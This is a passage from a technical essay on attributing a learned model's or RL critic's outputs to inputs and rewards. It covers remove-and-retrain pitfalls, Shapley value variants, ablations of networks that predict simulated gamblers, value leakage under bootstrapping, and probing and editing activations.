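Their test on artificial data raises another possibility, that the original model relied on inputs containing no information about the answer. Only four of the 16 inputs were informative, and they deleted the other 12 first. A fixed linear model quickly became less accurate, while retrained models stayed accurate until they began deleting the informative inputs. They took this as evidence that the test without retraining was misleading. However, all 16 inputs shared the same strong noise, and a linear model can use uninformative inputs to cancel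 the noise in informative ones.

Suppose a model has to recover a weak signal S from three inputs, N + S, N + 2S and N, where N is strong noise and each input also has a little measurement error. The best linear model subtracts the third input from the second, which leaves 2S. If a researcher sets the third input to zero, the fixed model outputs N + 2S, which is mostly noise. A model retrained without the third input can subtract the first from the second to get S, so it does almost as well as the original. Retraining correctly shows that a model can do the task without the third input, even though the original model depended on it.

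The scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before using them to delete pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurred maps delete whole patches, whose content the retrained model can't fill in from neighbouring pixels. On photographs of birds with 90% of each image deleted, retrained classifiers reached 61.95% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 5.33% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither pattern depended on any classifier, so the gap of more than 56 points comes entirely from the images.

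### Credit for an input the model never uses

The choice between explaining a model and explaining its data also arises without retraining. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines two ways of applying Shapley values to a model's inputs. Both run the model on combinations of inputs, so they have to fill in the inputs that each combination leaves out. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the included inputs, while the observational version uses values that typically occur with the included ones.

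In one example, a linear model predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit because the model didn't use it. The observational version gave it credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference.

Chen and colleagues argue that either answer can be right, depending on the question. A person refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's model. In their loan experiment, changing the inputs that the interventional version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that the observational version ranked highest. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the biology rather than any one model, since many models might fit the data equally well. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined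 the response, the observational version found more of those genes.

This was a reply to critics of both versions. Some had objected to giving credit to unused inputs, and others to evaluating models on impossible combinations of inputs. Another group had concluded that having two versions was a serious problem for the whole approach. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

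By this standard, retraining with one reward removed explains the training procedure. That suits a designer deciding whether to keep the reward, but not an auditor who has to explain one deployed critic.

### Predicting the choices of simulated gamblers

Psychologists sometimes train a neural network to predict people's choices, remove some of its inputs and treat the loss of accuracy as a sign of what the people relied on. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tested this reasoning on simulated players, whose decision rules were known exactly.

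In the main task, each player chose among four slot machines 200 times while the machines' average payouts drifted. The players combined what they had learned about payouts with a tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice. Xie varied the weight on learned payouts from 0 to 1 in seven steps and trained separate networks at each step on 1,000 players. The networks were a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model and two smaller types, a GRU and a Transformer. The figures below are for the last 50 choices of 250 new players at weight 1, where players used only learned payouts.

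The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the player's actual choice. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 1.386. With the full history of choices and payouts, the Llama model scored 0.392. Retrained on choices alone, it scored 0.475. The payouts appear to matter little, because past choices already reflect which machines paid well.

Xie also took the networks trained on full histories and, without retraining them, replaced each player's payouts with another player's and left the choices unchanged. For comparison, he gave the same altered histories to the rule that had generated the choices.

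| Predictor | Real payouts | Another player's payouts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True decision rule | 0.356 | 2.423 | 2.067 |
| Llama | 0.392 | 0.586 | 0.194 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.870 | 0.458 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.084 |

Removing the payouts therefore worsens the Llama model's score by 0.083 with retraining and 0.194 without it, compared with 2.067 for the true rule. The first figure measures how much payouts add to what a network can learn from choices, and the second measures how strongly one trained network responds to payouts. Neither is a good guide to how much the players relied on payouts, because at this weight they relied on payouts alone.

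Models that predicted better didn't always respond more realistically to changed payouts, either. A simple reinforcement learning model with two fitted parameters predicted worse than all three networks, at 0.556. But when the payouts changed, its probabilities shifted more like those of the true rule, with an average error of 0.407, compared with 0.501 to 0.592 for the networks. In a second task, where players searched a 5 × 5 map for high payouts, the Llama model did better than the simple one on both measures.

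The result of an intervention also depends on how the researcher carries it out. In a separate check, the true rule lost 2.060 when it received another player's payouts but only 1.043 when every payout was set to 50. Deleting the payouts from the Transformer's input raised its score by 0.257 even for players who ignored payouts, probably because the network was reacting to an unfamiliar input format. Replacing payouts has a similar weakness, because the recorded choices no longer fit the payouts that supposedly led to them.

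For a critic, rollouts from the original and edited states can provide the reference that Xie got from the true rule.

### Value that leaks through a wall

A critic's estimate for a state can come partly from rewards that the policy never reaches from that state. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a high value on one side of a wall can raise the estimate on the other side. Bootstrapping can then spread the error to states further from the wall, as *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) describes. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues call this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018).

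In one experiment, a simulated agent moved in random directions on a flat map and observed its coordinates. One map had two rooms separated by a solid wall, with a reward zone only in the lower room, so the true value was zero everywhere in the upper room. One network learned from full returns and another by bootstrapping, both using the same 100 recorded runs. Averaging 1,000 rollouts from each point on a regular grid gave the true values. The network trained on full returns made errors only close to the wall, but the bootstrapped network overestimated values much further into the upper room.

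Penedones and colleagues worked out how far such an error spreads along a row of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. There are no rewards, so every true value is zero, but the critic is stuck with an estimate of α for state 0. From every other state, the agent moves away from state 0 with probability p and back towards it with probability q = 1 − p, where p is less than 0.5. Bootstrapping stops changing the estimates when

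V̂(s) = γ[pV̂(s + 1) + qV̂(s − 1)].

The only solution that stays bounded is V̂(s) = αρˢ, where

ρ = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ).

With p = 0.4, γ = 0.99 and α = 10, ρ is 0.956, so the estimate ten states away is still 6.4. With γ = 0.9, it is only 0.45. A high discount factor makes the leak worse because the target depends more heavily on the next estimate. Training on full returns would give zero everywhere except state 0.

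On a map with S-shaped corridors, the researchers also altered the network's input coordinates so that points on opposite sides of a wall were far apart. The leak disappeared, which supports their explanation that the leak arises from similar inputs.

Rollouts can reveal a leak but can't show which reward it came from. Suppose the lower room contains coins and gems, and the critic outputs 3 in the upper room. Rollouts from the upper room collect neither, so both shares are 0 and the residual is 3. The researcher then keeps the policy fixed and retrains only the critic, which outputs 1 without the coin reward and 2 without the gem reward. This suggests that 2 of the 3 points leaked from coins and 1 from gems. The exact ablation differences are both zero, because the true value of the upper room is zero with or without either reward. The evidence for where the leak came from is therefore the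 difference between the critics' errors, e(s) − e₋ₖ(s), which a researcher would normally try to eliminate.

The objection still applies, because the retrained critics might leak value differently from the original. The contributions of the different rewards also needn't add up exactly in a neural network. But if critics trained from many seeds leak coin value into the upper room, coins are the most likely explanation for the original critic's error there.

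### What only retraining can show

The most direct way to test which reward caused a critic to learn a value is to remove one reward and train again. An intervention on the finished network can't answer this question, because its weights already contain the effects of every reward it trained on.

Naderi and colleagues tested whether the Crafter critic valued nearby water more when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health than when it was better off. It did in 82% of cases, compared with about 23% expected from random outputs. This shows that the fixed critic combines information about water, thirst and health, but not whether it learned to do so from the small rewards for health or because a dead agent can't complete more achievements. Retraining without the health rewards would test this. If the pattern remained, the other rewards would be enough to teach it, though the health rewards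 might be enough as well.

The retrained agent is a different network, but this is also less of a problem than it first seems. A claim that coins caused the critic to output 12 is partly a claim about what the same training run would have produced without coins, which would also be a different network. Retraining with the original seed comes closest to reproducing that run, though chance can still affect the two runs differently. Averaging over seeds changes the question to what the training recipe usually produces. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) measures the effects of training examples within a single run, but it similarly recommends retraining for questions about the learning process in general.

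A failure to learn, like those of the search agents and the lava crossers, is also a real effect of removing a reward. It is a confound only when the researcher treats the difference between the original and retrained results as a share of the value that the original critic predicts.

Wei and colleagues propose a compromise called further training, which starts from the finished model. To adapt it to rewards, a researcher could freeze the policy, make two copies of the critic, and continue training one on the full reward and the other on the reward without coins. Suppose the original critic outputs 12 and, after this training, the first copy outputs 11 and the second outputs 6. The effect of removing coins is 11 − 6 = 5. Comparing the second copy with the original would give 6, but 1 point of that comes from the extra training alone. The researcher would repeat this with different random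 orderings of the data and average the results.

This test measures how sensitive the given critic is to losing the coin reward in further training, not how much coins contributed to its past training. The result also depends on the amount of extra training. After a few updates the second copy has barely changed, and after a great many it may retain little of the original. Wei and colleagues found a related problem when they used gradients to approximate further training without a given example. The simplest approximations were sometimes good at first but got worse as training continued.

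### Probing and editing activations

A researcher can study how a particular critic calculates its output by looking at its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. The researcher trains a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict the collected share of coins from the activations. Rollout accounting could supply the training labels by measuring that share in many states. If the probe works on new states, the activations contain information about coins specifically.

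The critic might not use that information. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that language models acting as agents can encode which action is better without choosing accordingly. These models had no critic, so the researchers trained probes to read the values of possible actions from the models' activations. In a simulated web shop, they estimated each product's value from 40 continuations. Given pairs of products, the probes identified the better one 80% to 84% of the time, but the agents chose it only about half the time, close to chance.

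Editing the activations can test whether the critic uses the information. If the probe has found the direction that represents coins, moving the activations in that direction should change the critic's output. When Luo and colleagues tried this with their agents, it had weak and inconsistent effects on which actions the agents chose.

One possible reason is redundancy. Suppose two units in a critic, A and B, both rise with the number of coins left, but the output depends only on A. A probe that reads B predicts the coins perfectly, yet changing B does nothing to the output. Luo and colleagues had more success with a second method, which learned how activations normally differ between actions or situations of different value and added that difference. In the two-unit example, this would move A and B together, so the output would change. But it would also move everything else that usually changes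 with the coins, such as a unit that tracks how long the episode is likely to last, so a change in the output wouldn't prove that the critic was using the coins themselves.

Edits along a probe's direction can work well in other networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports edits that made an agent plan and follow a long route instead of its usual short one. These edits succeeded far more often than edits based on random probes. The comparison matters because any large enough edit can push activations into a range the network never produces without edits, much as deleting 90% of the pixels did to the image classifier. For a critic, a researcher would also want to check that an edit equivalent to one more coin raises the output by about the value of a coin, and that an equally large random edit doesn't.
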